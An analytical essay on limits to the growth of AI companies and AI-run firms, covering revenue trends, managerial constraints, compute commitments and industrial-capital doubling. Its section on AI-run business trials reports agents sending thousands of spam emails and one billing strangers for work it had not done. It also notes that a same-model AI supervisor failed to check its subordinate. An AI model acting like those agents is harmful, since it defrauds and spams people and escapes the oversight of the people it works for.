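Some of the swings at Anthropic and OpenAI come from customers moving between them. Adding the two companies' revenue together removes this effect. The totals up to August come from You and Bye, and the last total adds Anthropic's run rate at the end of October to OpenAI's flat $50 billion.

| Period | Combined run rate | Equivalent yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1 |
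| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.6 |
| January to March 2026 | $30 billion to $55 billion | 11 |
| April to July 2026 | $55 billion to $105 billion | 7 |
| August to October 2026 | $105 billion to $131 billion | 2.4 |

The dates of the reported figures are approximate, so the last three growth factors are too. But the slowdown is much too large for errors in the dates to explain.

In August, when growth was still close to its fastest, You and Bye offered two possible explanations for the surge. One was that it was a single burst. Around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, coding agents became good enough for programmers to hand them real work, and revenue rose sharply as programmers adopted them. Growth should slow once most people who want such an agent have one. Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which took OpenAI's revenue from tens of millions of dollars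 to an annualised $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed to about 3× in 2024.

Alternatively, coding agents may be one of a series of new abilities, each of which opens a market with its own S-curve. The next might be agents that can carry out large projects or do office work outside software. If so, future growth depends largely on how many such abilities are still to come.

The autumn figures fit the first account better. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is approaching saturation. Most American computer programmers already use AI at work. They could still use it for much more of their work, but the easiest customers have already been won.

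The slowdown may also have more temporary causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's weak third quarter to unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and possibly the summer season. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and October's figures suggest he was right about Anthropic. But competition from OpenAI can't explain why OpenAI slowed down at the same time. Google, Amazon and Chinese developers may have taken some of the missing revenue, and competition has pushed prices down. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so they account for only a small part of the slowdown.

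GPT-6 Astra fits the second account poorly. It was far more capable than its predecessors when it came out in September, and OpenAI's run rate jumped that month. Yet combined revenue grew more slowly in the three months around its release than in any other period in the table. If each advance promptly opened a new market, revenue growth should have sped up. Defenders of the account would probably reply that customers such as hospitals, unlike programmers, have to reorganise before they can use much of what new models can do.

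Over a longer period, the idea of a series of surges looks stronger. Chatbots and then coding agents have each produced a surge within four years, and combined revenue has grown by an average factor of 4.3 a year since the start of 2024, including the slow months. Something about the technology has kept creating demand. Independent lucky years can't plausibly explain this growth, because even under Fu and colleagues' fat-tailed formula, fewer than one firm in a million would triple three years in a row.

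The best guess is probably that revenue will grow in bursts, separated by slower stretches of unpredictable length. A new surge among customers outside software would be strong evidence for this pattern. So far most of the extra revenue seems to have come from coding, and the new businesses OpenAI mentions, advertising and cybersecurity, have not been large enough to lift its total revenue.

An AI-run enterprise that released new products more often than other firms would end up selling many different things. That should make its growth more reliable but less explosive, since a surge in one product increases total revenue by a smaller percentage when the firm already sells a hundred others.

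### How far to trust the base rates

In February 2026, Mauboussin and Callahan gave a low probability to OpenAI's forecast of $145 billion in revenue for 2029, which then looked 9.5 standard deviations away. Less than a year later, OpenAI's run rate has reached $50 billion, and revenue would need to grow about 1.5× a year to meet the forecast. That is still faster than the median of 1.3× for the seven companies on Epoch AI's list, but ByteDance and Nvidia have both sustained that rate for five years, so the forecast now looks ambitious rather than extremely unlikely.

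*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

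This is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on base rates, because Mauboussin and Callahan hold up superforecasters as a model of how to start from an initial belief and update it. The superforecasters went far above the base rate to account for AI, but still not far enough. Growth of 6% or 7% a year would have taken the two companies from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $32 billion at the end. The forecast of $90 billion assumed that revenue would triple, which is far outside the experience of firms that size.

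Todd's results are weaker evidence than they look, though. Forecasts about OpenAI, Anthropic and AI benchmarks all depend on how useful the same few models turn out to be, so someone who underestimated the models would have got nearly all of them wrong for that one reason. The scoring also came just after the fastest growth in the industry's history. Company leaders have erred in both directions. OpenAI's plan in 2025 implied about $30 billion of revenue for 2026, which it will probably exceed, while its target for the fourth quarter now looks much too high.

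Base rates for large companies have been poor at predicting early growth in firms with a single new product and millions of potential buyers, because most large companies are not like that. They have been better at predicting later growth. Moderna, Gilead and Zoom all stopped growing fast once they had reached the customers who needed them most, and the two AI companies' combined revenue growth has slowed from 11× to 2.4× within a year.

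Few precedents remain for growth at Anthropic's current size. The largest doubling on Epoch AI's list is Nvidia's, from $61 billion to $130 billion in a year. To match it, Anthropic would need about $36 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2027, which it could reach by growing slightly more slowly than it has since July. Epoch AI found no company that had doubled from a higher level, so a forecast beyond that point has to rest on what would limit the firm's growth.

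## Management as a limit on growth, and whether AI removes it

A firm that opens a hundred new branches needs a hundred people who can run them. The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that no firm can get such people quickly, however much money it has, and that this shortage is typically the main obstacle to faster growth. An AI-run enterprise might avoid the problem by copying a good manager instead of training new ones.

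### Why experienced managers are scarce

Penrose described a firm as "a collection of individuals who have experience working together". Managers who plan an expansion have to know what the firm can do, who is good at what and how one department's decisions affect another's. *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (Tan and Mahoney, 2007) explains that Penrose thought this knowledge too complex to write down as a blueprint. Even a talented manager hired from a rival has to acquire it by working alongside the existing managers.

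Training newcomers takes time from the managers who also run the firm and plan its expansion. If the firm expands faster than these managers can handle, its operations suffer and the newcomers learn little. The firm then starts the next period short of experienced managers and grows more slowly, a slowdown known as the Penrose effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm has 100 experienced managers. Running it takes the full time of 80 of them, and training one newcomer takes 40% of a manager's year. The other 20 can train 50 newcomers, so after a year the firm has 150 experienced managers and can be 1.5 times as large. It can grow at this rate every year. Suppose instead that it doubles in size in the first year, hiring 100 newcomers although it can train only 50. It then needs 160 experienced managers and has 150. Nobody has time to train anyone, so growth stops. After two years, the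 firm that grew more slowly is 2.25 times its original size, while the firm that doubled is still at 2 times.

This limits how fast a firm can grow, but not how big it can get. Once managers have made an expansion routine, they have spare time, which Penrose thought gave the firm a reason to expand again.

The economists Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool argued more generally in 1989 that some assets cost more when a firm builds them in a hurry, an effect they called "time compression diseconomies". Their best-known example is a business student who takes a two-year course in one year and learns less, even with twice as much teaching. A reputation for reliability also takes time to build, because however much a firm spends on quality, customers can't know that its machines last ten years until ten years have passed.

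### How strong the evidence is

Tan and Mahoney tested Penrose's theory on Japanese manufacturers that entered American industries between 1978 and 1990. They began with 324 investments and had complete data on 118, made by 92 firms. For those 118, employment rose by an average of 186% in the first three years and 47% in the next three.

Some slowdown is normal for any young business, so the test for a Penrose effect is whether the firms that grew fastest at first later grew more slowly than the others. On average, they grew slightly faster. Fast starters tended to grow more slowly than slow starters later only if they had sent few employees from Japan to train the local staff, or if they had entered an industry with unpredictable sales. Firms with a long history in Japan found it easier to keep growing, perhaps because they had well-tested routines to pass on.

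These results fit Penrose's mechanism quite well, but they come from a small sample and may depend heavily on a few very fast growers. The firms also chose how many trainers to send, and may have sent more to the subsidiaries they already expected to keep growing, in which case the trainers did not cause the growth.

An earlier study of Japanese firms in America, *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005), also found the effect only in some industries, including those that relied heavily on knowledge that is hard to write down. Tan and Mahoney call the research before theirs "supportive, but not robust". They also cite two studies in which American chains grew faster by franchising than by opening their own outlets. Franchisees bring their own money and effort, and need less supervision than employed managers.

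The largest test is *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory* (Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007), which followed 6,433 Swedish firms that grew between 1987 and 1996 and separated organic growth from growth by acquisition. Among firms growing in a given year, those that had grown faster organically in any of the previous three years grew more slowly. Earlier growth by acquisition had the opposite effect and seemed to make later organic growth easier.

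When Lockett and colleagues included the years in which these firms shrank or stood still, the effect of past organic growth was about the same size but too variable to distinguish from zero. Leaving those years out is a serious weakness, because choosing cases by the outcome being explained can distort the result. A firm that hires workers for one large order and then lets them go would also show fast growth followed by slow growth, even with no shortage of managers.

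Lockett and colleagues themselves doubt that management is the whole explanation. They suggest that firms take the easiest opportunities first, so later growth is harder to find. Penrose had assumed that opportunities were plentiful, which was more reasonable for manufacturers in the 1950s. Lockett and colleagues also cite the economist Paul Geroski, who argued that the costs of adding managers can't be very high, because they show up so little in data on firms' growth.

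*The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited* (Gander, 2010) tested Penrose's argument using official American statistics on occupations from 2003 to 2006. If Penrose was right, the number of managers should grow somewhat faster than the firm, whereas both should grow at the same rate if management is no obstacle. The results strongly favoured Penrose. They show that growth requires more and more managers, which is a rising cost, but they don't show that a firm that grows fast this year will grow slowly next year.

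The Penrose effect is therefore probably real but modest, and strongest where the work is complex and hard to explain to newcomers. None of these studies identifies a growth rate above which management breaks down. The effect matters less when a firm can sell more without hiring many more people. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year under human managers, partly because one model can serve a million programmers.

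### Copying a manager

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI would abolish the shortage of experienced people. He is describing future models that can do basically anything a human can. Once one of these knows a company thoroughly, the company can copy it with all its skill, judgement and unwritten knowledge, or copy a whole team that already works well together. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central AI would then learn from everything the copies saw.

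This directly answers Penrose's argument. In the worked example, growth depends on how much of a manager's time it takes to train a newcomer. Reducing that time from 40% of a year to 10% would raise the growth factor from 1.5 to 3. Copying would reduce the training time to almost nothing, though the copies would need computing power. Copying a team would also preserve its members' experience of working together, which no human firm can do.

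Patel gives only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. I would put the part about training higher, if AI becomes as capable as he assumes, because copying software is easy. I am less confident in his broader claims about how fast the firm could grow.

Copying only helps with knowledge that somebody already has. A firm that enters a new country or launches a new product needs to learn things that no copy knows yet. Even if a million copies read every document about the new market in an hour, they would still have to wait until next year to find out whether customers renew their contracts. Dierickx and Cool's problem remains wherever learning depends on waiting for something to happen. If Lockett and colleagues are right that firms slow down because they run out of easy opportunities, much of that slowdown would remain too.

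Copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 branch managers has a 1% chance each year of making a mistake that ruins the branch. If their mistakes are independent, the firm loses about ten branches a year and survives. If the managers are identical copies that all make the same mistake at once, the firm loses nothing in most years and every branch about once a century. The average loss is the same, but one shared mistake can bankrupt the second firm. It could reduce the danger by using several different models or by trying out each decision in a few branches first. Both precautions would reduce the speed and simplicity that made copying attractive.

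Someone also has to supervise the copies. Patel expects conflicts of interest to disappear inside the firm, since every copy would pursue the same goal, but to get worse between the AI managers and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing by comparison. If the owners want people to check the work, Penrose's limit partly applies again. If one person can oversee 100 AI managers, the firm can add AI managers only as fast as it can train people to oversee them. Better tools might let one person oversee 10,000, and the firm could then become a hundred times larger, but after that its growth would again depend on training people. The owners could remove the limit entirely only by letting AI supervise AI and trusting the result.

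Finally, customers and suppliers don't multiply when the firm copies its managers. A hospital that buys from the enterprise still needs its own staff to compare offers, run a trial and sign the contract. Suppliers with human managers still face the Penrose effect. An enterprise that triples its orders every year needs suppliers that can triple their output every year, or it has to learn to make the goods itself.

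### Running a large firm from the centre

Copying an AI would provide enough managers, but somebody would still have to coordinate them. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can't run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers are loyal and which shelves are empty, and much of this never reaches the planners. The same argument applies to big companies, which is one reason head offices leave many decisions to local managers.

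Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both of the obstacles to central control. It can turn local knowledge into data that head office can use, and it can process much more data than a human head office could. They represent this with a model of a firm with *N* branches, of which head office can keep track of only *K*. Coordination multiplies the value of a local manager's effort by λ. Working alone, a manager could get a fraction α of the uncoordinated value. If the branches are alike and their knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is sure to produce more than local ownership when

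λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

If a firm has 100 branches, an α of one half, and a head office that can keep track of ten branches, coordination has to make local effort 15 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets head office keep track of all 100, a factor of 1.5 is enough. Central ownership can also be better below these values, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the model, local ownership is better when local knowledge can't be transferred at all.

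The early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Many other things changed in retailing over those decades, so information technology can't explain all of the increase. Their combined share also grew slowly, at roughly 2% a year.

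Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several reasons some decisions might stay local. AI may handle rare cases badly because it has little data on them. Laws may require a human decision, as they do in parts of medicine and finance, and customers may want one. They expect the technical obstacles to shrink as AI improves. Patel adds a problem that better AI might not solve. A company's internal plans must be tested against profits and losses in the market, and a company that grows too large may lose touch with what its customers want.

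Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model covers how large and centralised firms should be, but not how fast they can get there. It still matters for speed, because a firm that multiplied its managers but couldn't coordinate them would soon have to stop growing. If they are right, an AI-run enterprise could keep growing at a size where a human organisation would be unmanageable.

### Businesses that AI has already run

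The experiments so far are tiny. The best documented is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and chatted with customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

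In the first phase, in early 2025, the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days.

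In the second phase, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models and better tools eliminated most of the loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure and check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The older Japanese firms in Tan and Mahoney's study may have benefited from their routines in a similar way.

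Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, called Seymour Cash, to make it more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss approved requests for lenient treatment eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 American law, until an employee warned them. Anthropic thinks they had the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. This is a small but clear example of why one copy of a model is a poor check on another.

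Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, and instructions to make a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna interviewed and hired the staff. Andon Labs was their legal employer and guaranteed their pay (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026 one employee lost their job after being late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a lateness policy but forgotten it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna recommended the dismissal, and humans reviewed it and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

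An agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, had similar trouble managing a café in Stockholm. It arranged the electricity, permits and wholesale accounts competently, but it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees (Landymore 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*) and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Andon Labs thinks Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once.

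Luna's and Mona's forgetfulness is a bigger problem for the copying argument than their bad purchases. Patel's firm copies an AI manager that already knows the company thoroughly. An agent that forgets its own rules and orders is not yet an experienced manager worth copying. Better memory may well solve this, and the solution would spread to every copy at once.

The newest trials left the agents on their own, with less money and less time. Bottleneck Labs, which studies autonomous businesses, gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the models earned nothing in 72 hours. They sent 2,797 spam emails, and one of them billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. An enterprise that behaved like this at scale would soon lose its bank account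 and its email provider, so poor supervision can limit growth as well as cause harm.

In a trial that Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026, three of the strongest public models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89 per business. According to *Make Me a Million-Bench* (SnipVote, 2026), an AI-written summary of the results, Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model to make any sales, totalling $698. It lost $203 per business.

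Seventy-seven hours is a very short time to build a business, and most human founders would probably have lost money too. Longer trials avoid this problem, but researchers can only run them quickly in simulation. In a Princeton test that simulated 500 days at a start-up, only three models finished with more money than they started with, The Decoder reports.

The most encouraging result comes from Skyfall AI, which put its system, Steve-001, in charge of three existing businesses it had bought. One more than doubled its monthly revenue, while another's was still 3% below its level at the time of purchase (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). Three businesses are too few to tell good management from luck, but the contrast with the start-ups makes sense because an existing business already has customers and a product they want.

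| Business | Money provided | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café in Stockholm | $21,000 | $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent in the first month, including set-up costs | Landymore |
| Shop in San Francisco | $100,000 | Losing money, with no customers when a reporter visited | Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) |
| Seven start-ups | $300 each | No revenue in 72 hours | Bottleneck Labs |
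| Fifteen start-ups | $1,000 each | All lost money in 77 hours | Faisal |
| Three acquired businesses | Purchase price | One up 127.7% in monthly revenue, one down 3% | Stanciuc |

### Large revenues with few employees

Another test of whether management still limits growth is whether firms can earn a lot with very few people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI will make one-person, billion-dollar companies possible. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes founders who use AI agents to answer sales emails and watch their finances. But tens of thousands of American businesses without any employees already took in more than a million dollars each year before ChatGPT existed.

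Company filings provide firmer examples, but these are of firms with human managers. WhatsApp had about 450 million monthly users and 55 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. Its revenue the previous year was $10 million, or less than $200,000 per employee. A small staff could run a service for hundreds of millions of people, but the company had hardly begun to charge them.

Nvidia had about 36,000 employees when its annual revenue reached $130 billion, or about $3.6 million per employee. Amazon has about 1.5 million employees and takes in roughly half a million dollars per employee. Cheniere, the natural gas exporter, had revenue of over $20 million per employee in 2022, but it paid much of that to the producers who supplied the gas. Revenue per employee can therefore be high because a firm buys most of what it sells from others, or because it pays other companies to do the labour-intensive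 work, as Nvidia does to have its chips made.

These ratios give a rough idea of how much work AI would have to take over. An enterprise with $2.6 trillion in sales, or about 1% of world output, would need the equivalent of about 700,000 employees at Nvidia's ratio and about five million at Amazon's.

No AI-run business is close to this size. If the five businesses that Claude Fable 5.2 started had kept selling at the same pace for a year, they would have taken in about $80,000 together, less than a thirty-millionth of $2.6 trillion. The first large AI-run enterprise is therefore more likely to begin as an existing company that hands its management over to AI one department at a time. Such a company would already have customers, suppliers, records the AI could learn from, and experienced managers who could correct the AI's mistakes.

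## Factories, chips and capital as a limit on growth

An enterprise that copies its AI managers needs computers to run the copies, and if it makes physical goods it also needs factories. Building either takes time, even for a firm that already has customers and staff.

### Why capacity arrives late

A large factory usually takes one to two years to build, though a company in a hurry can do it faster. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. The machines inside come from suppliers that have other orders to fill, and a supplier won't double its capacity for one customer unless it expects the orders to continue. Delays therefore add up along the supply chain. A data centre needs chips, the chipmaker needs lithography machines to print them, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind.

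The firm also has to pay for new plant before it can sell what the plant produces. If it needs $1 of plant for every $1 of annual sales, tripling its sales in a year requires new plant worth twice its current annual sales. It needs lenders or investors to fund this, and they will want to know who repays them if demand is lower than expected.

Fast growth makes it much harder to order the right amount of capacity. A firm that orders 18 months ahead and expects to grow 3× a year needs 5.2 times its present capacity (3 to the power 1.5). If demand grows only 2× a year, nearly half of that capacity stands idle. If it grows 5× a year, the firm has to turn away more than half of the demand. A firm that expects 1.2× growth and gets 1.1× has only 12% of its capacity idle.

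### Revenue pays for compute, and compute limits revenue

An AI company's plant is mostly compute, the computing power supplied by chips in data centres. The company uses compute to train each model and to run it whenever a customer uses it. Revenue pays for more compute, which makes better models and more sales possible.

This has worked well for Anthropic so far. It took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Compute and infrastructure fell from 160% of its revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

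Revenue can grow faster than hardware. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for that half-year, or 15% of revenue. That cost had risen 135% in a year, while revenue rose 1,300%. Much of the other compute went into developing future models, so Anthropic could serve more customers by taking chips from research, at the risk of a weaker next model.

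Even so, Anthropic has been short of compute. The filing for its stock-market listing says that "customer demand exceeds available compute" and that the company has underestimated its needs before. Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and few people in the autumn of 2025 would have ordered enough for a twelvefold rise in quarterly revenue. Money was not the obstacle, since Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026 (Nolan).

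### Commitments of $895 billion

Anthropic now commits to capacity very early and on a very large scale. In its amended filing of 2 November, it reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $70 billion is due in the year to September 2027, half of the total is due by the end of 2030, and the rest runs to 2045. Some $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed amounts. Another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

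Committing to these sums is less reckless than it sounds. The payments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep compute at half of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $230 billion a year over that period, nearly three times October's run rate. Revenue growth of 1.5× a year would be enough, which is slow by Anthropic's standards but faster than the median of 1.3× for companies that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue.

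Anthropic is at risk because it has committed to spend much more than its customers have committed to spend with it. Some of its contracts require it to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Some of its power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, although its leases on chips from Broadcom last five. Many of its customers, however, can cut their use with little or no notice, and in June it had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, according to Kahn.

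Other companies financed most of the construction. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub compares this to a shop chain signing a 20-year lease before the mall exists, so that the developer can take the lease to a bank. Anthropic also secures buildings first and chooses most of the chips later, so it has less to guess in advance.

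Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's compute, invest in it and compete with it. Anthropic has warned that they could put their own needs first, according to Forlini. Suppliers would have even more reason to do so if an enterprise they supplied were on course to dominate the economy.

### The price of growing faster than supply

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The company explained that it had spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, at much higher prices than in its multi-year contracts, and had booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

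The donation charge was larger than the whole $1.5 billion swing from profit to loss. Without it, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted margin, which leaves out this charge and stock-based pay, still fell from 19% to 15%, and Nolan attributes most of that fall to the expensive compute. But if customers would have used just as much at the old prices, the quarter's $600 million of price cuts and discounts explain more than half of the fall. (Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which had become more valuable.)

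If short-term compute costs one and a half times as much as long-term compute, the extra cost would be $1.7 billion, or 10% of the quarter's revenue. That is expensive, but probably better than turning customers away and perhaps losing them to a rival for good. The loss is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic couldn't afford its growth, but it shows that even a rich company has to pay heavily for capacity it didn't order in time.

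Short-term capacity is also less secure. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and that from early 2027 either side can end them with 90 days' notice. Much of the capacity meant to replace them arrives later.

### American aircraft production, 1940–44

One of the fastest physical expansions on record took place in the United States during the Second World War.

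| Year | Military aircraft built | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | – |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 3.2 |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 2.5 |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 1.1 |

Output rose sixteenfold in four years, doubling each year on average. The last row understates the growth because manufacturers had moved to heavier aircraft. Measured by weight, output rose by nearly half in 1944.

The government made this possible by removing the risks that normally hold a manufacturer back. In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year, so manufacturers knew they would have a buyer. The government paid for nearly nine-tenths of the new aircraft plant, often through the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body that owned factories and leased them to private companies. In February 1942 it stopped civilian car production, and carmakers switched their factories and workers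 to making engines, parts and whole aircraft. It also rationed aluminium and machine tools so that military producers got them first.

Construction still took time. Ford broke ground for its huge bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941 and completed only a few dozen aircraft in 1942. The plant did not reach its rate of one bomber an hour until 1944.

Private firms did most of this work, but a private firm could hardly have done it on its own account. It could have outbid its rivals for resources, but it couldn't have ordered them to stop making cars or give it their aluminium. It also couldn't have survived the fall in demand after the war. American factories built fewer than 2,000 military aircraft in 1946, and the government was left with the surplus plants. Anthropic's long contracts do some of what the Defense Plant Corporation did, since they assure builders that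 someone will pay. But that assurance depends on Anthropic's future sales, whereas the government could tax and borrow. An AI-run enterprise could probably match the wartime pace if a government wanted it to and paid for it, as might happen in an arms race.

### How fast capital could double without a labour shortage

The wartime aircraft industry grew by drawing workers and materials from the rest of the economy. If robots and AI could do all the work, how fast could the whole stock of machines, factories and power stations reproduce itself?

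Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for Forethought, estimate that the stock of physical capital would initially double in about a year, assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI to direct it. Their preferred method compares the value factories add with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions by mistake). If all that added value took the form of new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Human labour accounts for roughly half of the costs, but they think running automated factories day and night would more than make up for that. Better management by AI might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

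Their second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But robots on that scale would need new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper design and management then lower it to about one.

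The note isn't entirely consistent, because its appendix gives a final estimate of "a few years". Either way, the first doubling of the world's robots under full automation would be much faster than the most recent one, which took six years. Davidson and Hadshar also expect later doublings to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, eventually taking only days or weeks. That forecast relies on comparisons with fruit flies and rats and on learning curves extrapolated far beyond anything observed, so it deserves much less weight.

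### The input-output calculation

A series on the forum LessWrong takes more account of how industries depend on one another. It uses official tables of what each American industry buys from the others, how much equipment it needs and how fast that equipment wears out. Let *x* be the list of every industry's output. If the economy reinvests everything and all industries grow at the same rate *g*, then

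*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *Ax* is the goods that production uses up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment needed to grow. The maximum growth rate is the *g* at which all these equations balance. With one industry, *g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*b*. If producing a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires 80 cents of equipment in total, then *g* is 0.45/0.80, or 0.56 a year. At that rate, capital doubles in 1.2 years (0.69/0.56).

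Using the real tables, with 71 industries and robots at $30,000 each, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* finds a maximum growth rate of 0.53 a year if factories are used as intensively as they are now, and 0.71 if they run close to round the clock. These rates imply doubling in 1.3 years and one year, very near Forethought's estimate. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both calculations rely on American statistics and the same basic idea.

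The maximum rate applies only to an economy with the right mix of industries. Today's American economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal, so its mix would have to change first. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to expand. The table shows how long their output would take to double if nobody's consumption fell.

| Assumptions | First doubling | Second doubling |
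|---|---|---|
| Present intensity of use, no construction delay | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Close to round the clock, no construction delay | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| The same, with a half-year delay and half of output invested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| The same, with a one-year delay and 30% of output invested | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

The doubling time of "about a year" therefore applies once the change is complete. Four or five years is a better estimate for the first doubling after full automation.

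### Objections to fast doubling

Construction delays are the most obvious objection, but they slow growth less than one might expect. If equipment takes τ years to arrive, an economy growing at rate *g* has to start e^(*g*τ) times as much of it today as it would with no delay. In the one-industry version, the growth rate satisfies *g* × e^(*g*τ) = 0.71. A half-year delay lengthens the doubling time from one year to 1.3, a one-year delay to 1.5 and a two-year delay to 2.0. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model.

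Raw materials are a stronger objection. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and a new mine often takes more than ten years to open. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. But people usually had decades to do this. An economy that doubled every year or two would need such solutions almost at once, and it isn't clear that superhuman engineers could open mines and replace oil that quickly.

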